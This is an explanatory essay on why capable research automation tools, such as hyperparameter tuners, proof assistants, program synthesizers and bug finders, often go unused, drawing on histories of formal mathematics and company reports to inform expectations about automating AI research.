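# Why capable automated research tools often go unused, and what that implies for automating AI research

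## What it takes for a research tool to be worth using

Research automation means giving a machine or program part of a researcher's work, such as searching for a proof, writing code, pipetting samples, or tuning a statistical model. Tools for all of these have existed for decades, yet in several fields researchers spent years doing by hand what a tool could already do about as well. This matters for AI because a system that can do AI research speeds up AI progress only once people use it.

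Machine learning is an odd place to find the pattern, since there the people who passed over the tools were people who build learning algorithms for a living. A learning model has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone must fix before training starts. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, showed that a program could choose them well. Bayesian optimization, the method they refined, builds a statistical estimate of how the settings affect performance and uses it to pick the next settings to try. On several kinds of model it matched or beat expert tuning. Seven years later Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020*, asked authors at two leading conferences how they had set theirs. Almost half of the papers that tuned hyperparameters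 did so by hand, and most of the automatic tuning was grid search, which simply tries every combination from a fixed list. (Between a third and a half of the authors replied, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

Automated tools have also gone unused in biology and mathematics. *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* (Holland and Davies, 2020) cites a text-mining study in which 89% of life-science articles contained a manual protocol that had an automated alternative. The first programs for checking mathematical proofs date from 1967 and 1973. According to *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024), industry now commonly uses their successors to verify hardware and cryptographic protocols, but mathematicians have only recently begun to use them.

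### The tools and the work

Most of the history comes from four families of tools. Automated theorem provers search for proofs by themselves, while proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, check every step of a proof that a person or program has written in a formal language. Program synthesis tools generate a program from a specification, examples or a measurable goal such as speed. Laboratory robots range from benchtop pipetting machines to closed systems that grow cells unattended. AutoML (automated machine learning) tools choose and tune models, using methods such as Bayesian optimization.

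AI research is a chain of different jobs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for metrics to track such automation, divide it into four stages:

- coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue;
- designing experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data;
- running them, which for a large training run means spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure;
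- analysing the results, which feeds new ideas.

AutoML automates part of designing and running experiments, and program synthesis automates part of the coding, but neither covers choosing what is worth studying. Speeding up one stage also leaves the others as slow as before, which limits how much faster the whole process can get, as Amdahl's law describes.

### Capability, availability, adoption and benefit

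A tool is capable of a task if it can do the task usefully under some realistic conditions. It is available if a researcher who wants it can get it. Adoption means routine use in real work, rather than a trial, a purchase or a demonstration. Benefit is whatever the user or the institution gains from that use. People often treat evidence of one of these as evidence of the next, and they are wrong often enough to matter.

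Commercial cloud labs, which use robots to run experiments for remote customers, already exist, but Armer, Letronne and DeBenedictis (2023), in *Support academic access to automated cloud labs to improve reproducibility*, describe barriers that keep academics from using them. Tools can also go unused after they are bought. Rupp, Ries and colleagues (2023), in *Can I benefit from laboratory automation?*, warn of machines that institutions buy because they have money left at the end of the year, and that then sit unused and take up bench space.

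Benefit can also trail adoption by months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools and kept climbing with practice, but the company came close to its target only in the tenth month. Adoption can even happen without evidence of benefit, as when doctors gave the drug lidocaine preventively to heart-attack patients for 25 years.

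The lidocaine case comes from *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011), a review of how medical researchers measure the delay before research reaches patients. The review gives reason to distrust any single figure for that delay, including the often repeated 17 years. Morris and colleagues found three estimates of 17 years that covered different parts of the process, and one of them was a sum of averages taken from other studies. Only one study they reviewed took actual use in practice as its end point.

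Adoption lag here means the time from when a tool first does a task usefully to when most of those who could benefit use it routinely. Economists often start counting earlier. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, count from invention and find that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 47 years later. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the approach to 31 technologies and finds a lag of 41 years. It estimates intensity of use separately, since a country can adopt a technology early and use little of it. Measuring from invention includes years in which a technology barely worked, so neither figure transfers to research tools. For automatic tuning, the lag would start in 2012 at the latest, and the conference survey implies that it lasted at least seven years, provided that most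 of the authors surveyed could have benefited.

### Four frictions

A friction is anything other than lack of capability that keeps a useful tool from being used. Four of them recur.

Trust is the most familiar requirement. *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which practitioners conceded that automatic methods produced good models but refused to use them because they did not want to answer for models they did not understand.

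Integration cost is the time and money it takes to fit a tool to existing data, equipment, software and habits. Very small details can add to it. Holland and Davies explain that a difference between two brands of plastic labware, too small for a person handling them to notice, can make a robot with rigid grippers useless.

Incentives are the rewards a researcher does or doesn't get for using the tool. Avigad observes in *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) that many students now drawn to proof assistants will later apply for jobs in mathematics departments, which have yet to work out how to value work done with these tools.

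Verification is the work of finding out whether a tool's output is right. When output doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, so did the number of changes each reviewer handled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that the same pressure on developers elsewhere led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The amount of work needed varies enormously by task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) singles out mathematical proofs and formally verified code as work that people can delegate without trusting whoever does it, because a program can check the result.

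### A rule for when to delegate

A small calculation shows how these frictions act on a decision. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand. A tool succeeds with probability p, each use costs s hours to set up and c hours to check, and the researcher redoes the failures by hand. The expected time with the tool is

s + c + (1 − p) × H

and that is less than H whenever s + c is less than p × H. The difference between the two sides is the time saved.

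Suppose a researcher can delegate a ten-hour task to a tool that succeeds 60% of the time, with one hour of setup and two hours of checking. Delegating takes those 3 hours plus an expected 4 hours of redoing failed work, for a total of 7, so it saves 3 hours per use. If checking took seven hours instead, the total would rise to 12 and the researcher would lose 2 hours per use, even though the tool was just as capable. The tool would then have to succeed 80% of the time to break even, and one that never failed would save only 2 hours if the researcher kept checking it. Once setup and checking together take as long as the task itself, a more capable tool can't save time unless checking becomes faster or the researcher trusts the tool enough to check less.

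Users also have to spend time learning the tool once. If that takes 40 hours, the version with two hours of checking needs 14 uses to break even, which takes seven weeks for someone who does the task twice a week and seven years for someone who does it twice a year. Proof assistants take especially long to learn. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) describes an investment so large that a user usually learns only one, and so only one logic and one notation. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) predicts a similar threshold for mathematics as a whole, with formal work becoming generally adopted once its "formalization factor", the ratio of formal effort to ordinary effort, falls below 1.

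The rule accounts for integration effort through s and the 40 hours, and for verification through c. It accounts for trust through p, because the researcher's choice depends on the success rate they believe the tool has, whatever the true rate is. It does not account for incentives.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, applied the same formula to measured times, using the model's running time for s. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version.

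| Model | Share of outputs that beat the expert's | Speed-up before review | Speed-up after one try, review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

The fastest model left experts slower than they would have been with no AI. All three models are long out of date, but better models do not by themselves shorten the 109-minute review, which means that even an instant and infallible model would make the expert only about 3.7 times faster. The calculation also somewhat understates the models' usefulness, since it rejects every output that failed to beat the expert's, and the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing outputs was "acceptable but subpar". *Management as AI superpower*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, repeated the calculation for the later GPT-5.2, which won or tied 72% of the time,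 and found a saving of about three hours on a seven-hour task. The rule gives the same saving if review still takes 109 minutes.

People sometimes keep trying after the first failure. *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), an essay by a programmer, assumes that the user keeps prompting until the tool succeeds, which makes the expected time (s + c) / p. The break-even point is the same, but the potential savings and losses are larger. With two hours of checking, the ten-hour task now takes 5 hours on average, and with seven it takes more than 13. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is optimistic if the tool fails for a reason that persists. The essay is more useful for explaining why people misjudge the inputs. Users remember a ten-minute prompt that replaced four hours of work better than a wasted ten minutes, so they tend to overestimate p and forget much of the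 time they spent checking.

### What the rule leaves out

The biggest omission is undetected errors. Suppose checking catches nine in ten bad outputs, and each one it misses wastes 100 hours later. In the favourable example, 4% of uses then end in a hidden error. That is an expected loss of 4 hours per use, which turns a gain of about three hours into a small loss. Work done by hand also contains errors, which narrows the tool's disadvantage, but a machine can repeat one mistake across thousands of samples before anyone looks.

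*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model in which a worker decides whether to delegate and how carefully to check the output, while the employer bears its own losses from failure. The worker's expected payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in checking ability can lead two nearly identical workers to opposite choices. Workers who are bad at checking may rationally delegate and barely check, which benefits them at the employer's expense. This result is theoretical, but it doesn't assume that workers are lazy or biased.

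Even without hidden errors, a tool may save one person time while taking up someone else's. A developer whose colleagues do the reviewing can treat c as close to zero. At the company with the doubling target, the official count of merged changes reflected the developers' gain but not the reviewers' workload. Reversals and later fixes stayed flat, so quality had not visibly suffered.

Credit and enjoyment are harder to measure in hours. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) raises the concern that researchers, especially those early in their careers, will keep quiet about substantial AI help because they expect less credit for results obtained with it. That would distort both how much researchers use AI and how much of that use is recorded. Some people also enjoy the work a tool would take over, or learn from it. Hasebrook and colleagues found that practitioners tune models partly to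 understand them better, but the rule counts those hours only as time lost.

Not using a capable tool can therefore be the right decision. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, asked its own researchers why they did not use automatic tuning. They said that the tools were too complicated for the benefit, that they could do better by hand, or that they lacked the computing power. Although Mila was developing its own tuning tool, it granted that tuning by hand is efficient on a small budget, because researchers can reuse what they learned on similar models. Researchers in the conference survey typically tuned three to five settings per paper with fewer than 50 training runs, so some were probably right not to use automatic tuning. The 89% figure for biology articles likewise counts cases where an automated method exists, whether or not it would be worth using.

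## The historical record: theorem provers and proof assistants

Programs that could check mathematical proofs existed for about fifty years before more than a handful of mathematicians took an interest. Checking a finished formal proof takes only computer time, so verification should have been the smallest of the four frictions here. The effort went into writing the formal proof, and for most of those fifty years the people who did that work got little in return.

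### Searching for proofs and checking them

Avigad (2019) explains in *Automated reasoning for the working mathematician* why automated theorem provers work well only on some problems. They do well on large, uniform problems in a restricted language. But most interesting areas of mathematics are undecidable, so no procedure can answer every question in them, and the number of possible steps soon becomes too large for any computer to search. Proof assistants avoid this limit because a person supplies the ideas and the program checks the steps, but the person has to supply a great many steps.

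Take the lemma that the sum of two even numbers is even. A textbook proves it in a line: if m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). In Lean it can look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  omega
```

The top line states the lemma and names the two assumptions hm and hn. The "obtain" lines unpack them to get a and b, "use" supplies a + b as half of the sum, and "omega", a small automatic prover for whole-number arithmetic, does the algebra. "Even" is defined in Lean's library, so the lemma means what it seems to mean only if that definition is correct.

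Programs like omega are complicated and can contain bugs. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, traces the usual protection to Edinburgh LCF, a system announced in 1975. In LCF a theorem is a special type of data, and only one small piece of code, the kernel, can create it, by applying a rule of logic to axioms or to existing theorems. All other code has to go through the kernel. A bug in the search code can make a proof attempt fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. (Lean's kernel instead checks a complete record of the proof, to the same effect.)

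*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant, has ten rules and three axioms and takes up a few hundred lines of code. Someone can rely on a half-million-line HOL Light proof while leaving nearly all of it unread, but they have to trust the kernel and the machine it runs on, and read the final theorem and the definitions it uses.

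### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that formal verification would never give anyone confidence in a program. They compared it with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues at a blackboard and, if they find it interesting, writes it up and circulates it. Referees read it, and other mathematicians then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. At every stage, someone has a reason to look for mistakes and a chance to find them. The verification of a program, they argued, goes through none of this because it is too long and tedious for anyone to bear reading, so people could only take it on faith.

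The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that they had contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. Their prediction about software has failed in any case. They assumed that people must read a verification to believe it, but a trusted kernel removes that need. Paulson reports that in December 2025 Amazon's cloud division announced a new component for isolating customers from one another on its servers, backed by 260,000 lines of Isabelle that hardly anyone will read.

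The social process has also turned out to be less reliable than they thought. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, a collection of essays by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues (2022), describes a theorem about complex functions that Noel Baker published in 1970. Other mathematicians cited it, built on it and copied its method for about half a century before one of them noticed that a key step was false. The theorem and several later results that depended on it are now open questions again.

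De Millo and colleagues were more accurate about what mathematicians want from a proof. In an essay in the same collection, the algebraist Efim Zelmanov writes that the purpose of a proof is understanding. If a computer verified a proof in which he could see no big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem as if nothing had happened. A mathematician who feels this way gains little from a guarantee of correctness.

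### The QED manifesto and the Robbins problem

*The QED Manifesto* (1994), an anonymous pamphlet, proposed putting all important mathematics into a single computer system that would check every proof. It pointed out that as long as a simple program can check a proof, it makes no difference to soundness whether people, "dumb programs" or smart ones wrote it, which matters more now than it did in 1994.

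The pamphlet lists eleven faults in the systems of the time. Some are technical, such as too much code to trust and a logic that is too strong or too weak. Others concern users. The notation was unnatural, no two systems worked together reliably, and proof checkers were perhaps harder to use than any other kind of software. Most of the list criticizes other projects, but under "parochialism" it adds that disputes over scientific credit could be a main reason for QED itself to fail. The pamphlet also says that academics get little or no credit for designing better notation, because it is easy to do. QED's supporters had therefore identified incentives as an obstacle before they began.

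*The QED Manifesto* also estimated that expert users could formalise a proof in at most ten times the time a skilled mathematician needs to write it out for an advanced undergraduate textbook, and often in much less. It predicted that this much work would keep most mathematicians away, but expressed the hope that a tenth of one percent of them would be enough to build the system. Fewer than that joined, and in a 2009 message quoted in *The QED Manifesto today* (Friedman, 2009), Arnold Neumaier called the project "dead for over a decade".

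Two years after the manifesto, an automated prover solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Herbert Robbins had conjectured that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Robbins could not prove it, and Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that EQP, a prover developed at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof on 10 October 1996 after searching for about eight days. EQP couldn't write out its reasoning in enough detail to check mechanically, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter, a prover that could. McCune then ran Otter's version through a checker simple enough for a person to inspect.

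Mathematicians did not rush to use automated provers afterwards, perhaps because few research problems come in such a convenient form. EQP handles only equations, and the Robbins problem consists entirely of equations. In the early 1980s S. Winker had also proved that a weaker-looking condition would settle the conjecture, and EQP derived that condition. More than twenty years later, Avigad still found that automated provers had contributed to very few mathematical discoveries.

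### Why the QED future had not arrived by 2007

Wiedijk (2007), in *The QED manifesto revisited*, asked why no system like QED was in regular use. By then, users of all systems together had formalised 77 of a list of 100 well-known theorems, 63 of them in HOL Light, so the tools could handle serious mathematics. But very few people worked on formalising mathematics, and it had no "killer application". After a lot of hard work, they had a set of files with no further use, describing mathematics that people already understood and believed. The files also looked like program code, which most mathematicians do not enjoy reading.

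Wiedijk blamed the proof assistants as well as the mathematicians. He takes four ordinary statements, from calculus, algebra, category theory and set theory, and argues that none of the leading systems could express all four properly. Nor had anyone worked out how to run a shared library. Libraries with many contributors were badly organised, and the well-organised ones came from one person or a small group. Formalising undergraduate mathematics alone would take more than a hundred person-years, which is too much work for a small group.

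Dislike of code probably explains less of mathematicians' reluctance to use proof assistants than people in the field tend to assume. Löwe (2019), in *Why did mathematicians not embrace the vision of the QED manifesto?*, points out that virtually every mathematician now uses LaTeX, a typesetting language that also looks like code. Before the 1980s, specialists did the typesetting. In the 1990s students took up LaTeX, journals started to require it, and senior mathematicians followed. The difference seems to be that LaTeX produces a finished paper, which every mathematician needs, while a proof assistant gave extra certainty that a paper was right, which hardly any journal asked for.

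Mathematicians were not waiting for a new invention either. In *The QED Manifesto today*, Jones (2009) believed that all the provers then used to formalise mathematics, or their direct ancestors, were already available when QED began.

### What a formal proof cost

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. According to *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024), twelve referees worked on it for years, until they were exhausted and quit. The journal published the full proof nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification from the referees. Hales had meanwhile started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof and bypass them altogether.

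Flyspeck finished in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and half a million lines to formalize a 300-page text and three computer programs. Checking the hardest of the calculations takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team corrected hundreds of small errors, none of which invalidated the theorem.

The best-known software counterpart is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 verified lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Designing, writing and verifying it took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research and tools. A 2016 post on the seL4 blog microkerneldude, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, put the cost well below that of traditional high-assurance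 software, though still two to three times that of ordinary software.

The usual measure of the burden of formalising mathematics is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who built Automath, one of the earliest proof checkers. When Avigad and several students formalised the prime number theorem in 2004, the last part took about 4,000 lines of formal proof to cover five textbook pages. At 40 lines to a page, that is a factor of about 20.

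The factor is a poor guide to effort, because much of the work goes into things the formal proof needs but the textbook takes for granted. Isabelle's library in 2004 had no theory of integration, so Avigad had to choose a proof that avoided it. About ten years later, the library had grown enough that formalising the central limit theorem mostly meant working through a textbook page by page. Hales found that for most of Flyspeck, a week spent reworking the mathematics advanced the project more than a week spent formalising it. Nearly all of this work belongs in the setup cost s of the delegation rule from the previous section, and a good library lowers s for everyone who uses it later. But the people who write the library have to do that work themselves, and in 1994 or 2007 they could expect little credit for it.

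"Hammers" are meant to reduce the labour by combining automated provers with proof assistants. When Isabelle users reach a step that looks obvious but don't know which of the library's thousands of theorems would justify it, they can call Sledgehammer. It selects theorems that look relevant, translates them and the goal into the language of external automated provers, and runs those provers. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer records which theorems it used, and a small prover inside Isabelle rebuilds the argument so that the kernel can check it, which means users don't have to trust the external provers.

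Opinions differ widely on how much Sledgehammer helps. Paulson, who created it, told Avigad that it made proofs easy to move over from HOL Light without knowing much about the mathematics. Avigad found that it occasionally saved ten minutes of searching the library but failed most of the time, and many of the best formalisers he knew used almost no automation. Published tests of hammers look more favourable because they usually have a hammer re-prove theorems from a finished library. By then, someone has already found the right definitions and a convenient order for the lemmas, which is often the hard part.

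Avigad guessed that such a tool would be worth calling routinely if it had a modest success once in every three or four attempts, but not if it had one in twenty. The delegation rule leads to a similar conclusion. The kernel does the checking, so c is close to zero, and a tool that saves ten minutes once in twenty calls saves only 30 seconds per call on average, before subtracting the time spent waiting.

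Proof assistants were probably not worth using for most mathematicians, because an extra guarantee of correctness rarely justified ten times the writing time. If the adoption lag is counted from when a tool becomes worth using, it had arguably not yet begun for most of them. Chip makers started much earlier because one division error could lead to a recall.

### What brought mathematicians to Lean

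Avigad recalls that around 2016 one could count on one hand the mathematicians who used proof assistants to do mathematics. By 2019 a lively community had formed around Lean, which Leonardo de Moura had started developing in 2013.

Lean attracted mathematicians even though it had less automation than Isabelle. Sébastien Gouëzel, who studies dynamical systems, switched from Isabelle to Lean knowing this. Isabelle's logic made it hard even to define some of the objects Gouëzel wanted to work with, whereas Lean's could express all of them comfortably. Lean also had a shared library, mathlib, and a chat forum with dozens and sometimes hundreds of messages a day. When Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, complained that routine calculations were too hard, another user, Mario Carneiro, wrote tools for these calculations that became standard. Avigad thought small conveniences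 like these had made a bigger difference than powerful general provers, and found tab completion the most useful automation of all.

Mathlib went a long way towards solving the problem of keeping a library well organised when it has many contributors. Wiedijk wrote in 2007 that a "Wikipedia for formalized mathematics" was something to believe in only once it was visibly happening. In *QED manifesto revisited*, Buzzard (2020) copied the passage to the Lean forum and suggested asking Wiedijk whether it was now visibly happening. The big gap left in Mathlib's coverage of Imperial's first two years of undergraduate mathematics was complex analysis.

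Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, then asked for a formal check of a proof of his own that was so complicated he was not sure it was correct. Paulson calls the proof's confirmation in 2022 the first time that machine assistance settled a Fields medallist's concerns about new mathematics. Meeting a prominent user's real need was much closer to a killer application than re-proving famous theorems had been.

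These developments came within a few years and helped one another, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Paulson's project, which formalised a good deal of advanced mathematics in Isabelle over the same period, offers a rough comparison. Paulson thinks the project alone would have had little effect on mathematical practice, and credits Buzzard's tireless promotion of Lean for the change. That would suggest enthusiasm mattered more than capability, but it is one participant's judgement, and the two systems also differed in their logic.

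Despite the interest in proof assistants, most mathematicians were not using them routinely by the end of 2025. Paulson expected them mostly to keep working as they always had, while proof assistants gradually came into wider use. In an essay collected by Bayer and colleagues, Yuri Matiyasevich recalls predicting that within 25 years journals would refuse any paper without computer-checkable proofs. Ten years later, he knew of no new journal with such a rule and repeated the prediction, restarting the 25 years. In the same collection, Lamport wrote that he thought machine-checked proofs were practical in only a few situations and expected no change for a couple of decades.

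Some mathematicians do not want to formalise proofs. In an online exchange with robinadams, John Baez called formalising boring and agreed with the worry that it tends to impose consensus. robinadams replied that nobody should ever have to do it. Massot (2021), writing from inside the Lean community in *Why formalize mathematics?*, similarly reassures readers that formal proof adds to mathematicians' tools and takes nothing away. These examples do not show how common the reluctance is, but enthusiasts and sceptics describe the same situation.

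Lamport based his forecast in the collection by Bayer and colleagues on the view that few mathematicians would learn a formal language unless it made writing their proofs significantly easier. AI systems that write formal proofs take over much of the labour, so his forecast may prove too pessimistic. Ordinary mathematicians may still not use proof assistants daily, because they can benefit from an AI-written Lean proof without learning Lean. If that becomes normal, formal proofs could spread widely while the number of people who can write them stays small.

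### What the checker cannot settle

Anyone who relies on a formal proof still has to read the theorem, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Flyspeck represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set V of their centres, and HOL Light needs an exact condition for V to be a packing. In words, any two centres less than 2 apart must be the same point. In HOL Light, where "!" means "for all", "/\" means "and" and "&2" is the real number 2, the condition is:

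```
!u v. u IN V /\ v IN V /\ dist(u,v) < &2 ==> u = v
```

If someone had typed 3 instead of 2, the balls would have had to stay well apart, and the theorem would have been true but much weaker. The kernel would still have accepted a proof of it.

Such mistakes happen. Avigad and a group of students once proved the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classic theorem about prime numbers, using a faulty definition of "prime" from Isabelle's library. They later showed that under this definition there were no prime integers. Their proof still worked after the definition was corrected, but it had passed every check before then too. In Flyspeck, the team verified one of the project's three computer calculations in Isabelle, translated the resulting statement into HOL Light by hand, and added it there as an unproved assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

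*The QED Manifesto* conceded that no mechanical method can guarantee that a formula expresses what its user has in mind. Formal proof therefore reduces verification to reading the statement and its definitions. This is quick for the Kepler conjecture because the team that formalized the proof deliberately kept the statement simple. For a large program, the specification can itself be long and hard to get right, and no proof can establish that it describes what users want.

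A proof can also be checked without anyone understanding it. After EQP's success, McCune published a journal article with simpler proofs than the originals, the kind of reworking that De Millo and colleagues considered essential. There was time to do this for one theorem. If AI systems produce checked proofs faster than people can understand them, mathematicians may know that many results are true long before they know why, and people who use proofs mainly as a source of ideas will have to wait for someone to explain them.

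Mathematics is also unusually well suited to automated checking, because its claims can be stated exactly and a small program can check an argument completely. Biologists have no such program for checking whether a robot handled a sample properly, nor do machine-learning researchers for checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Easy and nearly perfect checking was not enough to get proof assistants adopted while using them remained laborious and poorly rewarded. Their history cannot show how long adoption takes in a field where checking is also difficult.

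## Company reports: program synthesis, bug finding and automatic repair

Software is harder to check than a formal proof but easier than a laboratory experiment. Anyone can run a program and see what it does, but few programs come with an exact statement of what they should do. Several companies have given tools that write, check or repair code to their own programmers or to their customers' programmers, and some have published what the programmers did with them.

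### Telling a computer what program to write

Program synthesis tools differ mainly in how the user states what the program should do. One way is to write a logical specification. For a program f that sorts lists, it has two conditions:

```
for every list x:
    f(x) is in ascending order, and
    f(x) contains exactly the same items as x
```

The tool then searches for a program and a proof that the program meets both conditions. If the user forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list counts as correct.

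Sorting is an easy case because its specification takes only two lines. A complete specification of a payroll system would have to cover every rule and exception that programmers normally settle while writing the code, and it could be as long as the code and as likely to contain mistakes. Noller and Gao (2021), in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, call writing formal specifications "notoriously difficult". When a specification is this hard to write, the setup time s in the delegation rule approaches H, the time needed to write the program by hand, so even a perfect synthesizer would save almost no time. This is probably the main reason synthesis from specifications has stayed rare.

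Examples take much less effort to write. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) presents a small language for rearranging text in spreadsheets and an algorithm that finds programs in it to fit a user's examples, typically in a fraction of a second. The method became Excel 2013's Flash Fill feature, which Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the first mass-market product of its kind.

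Suppose a user has a column of names and wants to turn "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R." Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* uses this example to show why the task is harder than it looks: the final R could come from either name. At least three programs fit:

| Name | Last word, then its own initial | Second word, then initial of first word | Last word, then initial of first word |
|---|---|---|---|
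| Rick Rashid | Rashid, R. | Rashid, R. | Rashid, R. |
| Ada Lovelace | Lovelace, L. | Lovelace, A. | Lovelace, A. |
| Mary Ann Evans | Evans, E. | Ann, M. | Evans, M. |

If the user types "Lovelace, A." as a second example, the program in the first column of results drops out. A third example, "Evans, M.", leaves only the last program, which in simplified notation is:

```
LastWord(name) + ", " + FirstLetter(FirstWord(name)) + "."
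```

Flash Fill searches millions of candidate programs and ranks them by how likely they are to be what the user meant, so it can often choose the right one even when others still fit the examples. It then runs that program on the remaining rows.

The user can check the output without reading the program. The results appear next to the original names, so anyone who knows how the list should look will notice "Ann, M." at once. If typing an entry takes six seconds and checking one takes a second, 500 rows take 50 minutes to type and a little over eight to check. The method is less safe for 50,000 rows, because nobody will look at them all and the odd names may be far down the list.

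A third kind of synthesis searches for code that scores well on a measure the user supplies, such as speed or the number of tests passed. The tool repeatedly changes the code and keeps the versions that score best. Its success depends on how fully the score reflects what the user wants.

### Selling a bug finder

Static analysis tools look for bugs in code without running it. Their users, like people who receive machine-written code, must decide whether the output is worth their time. Coverity, a company started by academics, began selling such a tool in 2002 and had about 700 customers by December 2009. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) describe what they had learned from these customers.

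The tool follows paths through a program and looks for places where the code breaks a rule, such as by acquiring a lock and never releasing it. To spare customers the work of writing specifications, Bessey and colleagues avoided asking for them wherever they could, and accepted that the tool would miss some bugs. Even primitive early versions found hundreds of errors in large systems, so the team expected a commercial version to need little more than "a pretty box".

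Integration turned out to be a much bigger job. To find a customer's code, the early version of the tool read the output of make, a common build program. One potential customer used a different build program, so Coverity had to move on to other companies. At another company, the tool misread the name of a folder, and a routine clean-up command then deleted every file on the machine. Customers also used compilers that accepted nonstandard C, so some of Coverity's best engineers worked full time on getting the tool to read it. They had to modify the commercial software that read the code in more than 400 places.

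False alarms were the next difficulty. Bessey and colleagues found that a false-alarm rate above 30% easily caused trouble. Users started to ignore the tool and to dismiss complicated reports that were true, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% on its established checks, but a customer whose first three or so reports were false tended to write off the tool. In terms of the delegation rule, these customers were estimating the success rate p from only a few reports. If false alarms occurred at random, the first three reports would all be false for one customer in 37 at a 30% rate, and for one in 125 at a 20% rate.

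Some users confidently rejected true reports. One programmer wrongly insisted that a loop always runs at least once, and another that the C standard allows a program to write one item past the end of an array. More often, users labelled a report false because they did not understand it. For many years Coverity gave up on checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, because these errors were easier to find than to explain. The product therefore lagged behind the research prototype in some respects, held back by users' limited ability to verify its reports.

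Incentives could even make customers resist a better tool. At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about half of them. Version 3.6 then reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the count was supposed to fall, and the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work. Some customers never upgraded, and others refused to upgrade before a release, when finding new bugs would have been most useful. Coverity tried to keep the results from changing by more than 5% between releases, which ruled out whole classes of analysis techniques.

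Bessey and colleagues had a product to sell, and they warn about drawing lessons from a single company. But most of these stories embarrass Coverity or its customers, which makes them easier to believe than a list of successes. The stories also describe what people did with code their employers depended on, which a survey of attitudes can't show.

### The same warnings at a different moment

Facebook had a more direct comparison, because it delivered one tool's output in two ways. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that Infer, a static analysis tool, at first ran every night on all of the company's Android code. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms.

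The team then ran Infer on each code change when a developer submitted it for review, and posted the warnings next to human reviewers' comments. Developers now fixed over 70% of the warnings, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

This surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers. The developers explained that a warning about old code forces them to drop one problem and reconstruct another, and that the code may have nothing to do with their current work. During review, they already have the relevant code in mind and expect criticism of it. A warning sent as a separate task also competes with many others, since one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, according to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021). Warnings have to arrive quickly to be useful during review, so Infer analysed only the change. It usually finished within 15 to 20 minutes, while a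 run on a whole app could take more than an hour.

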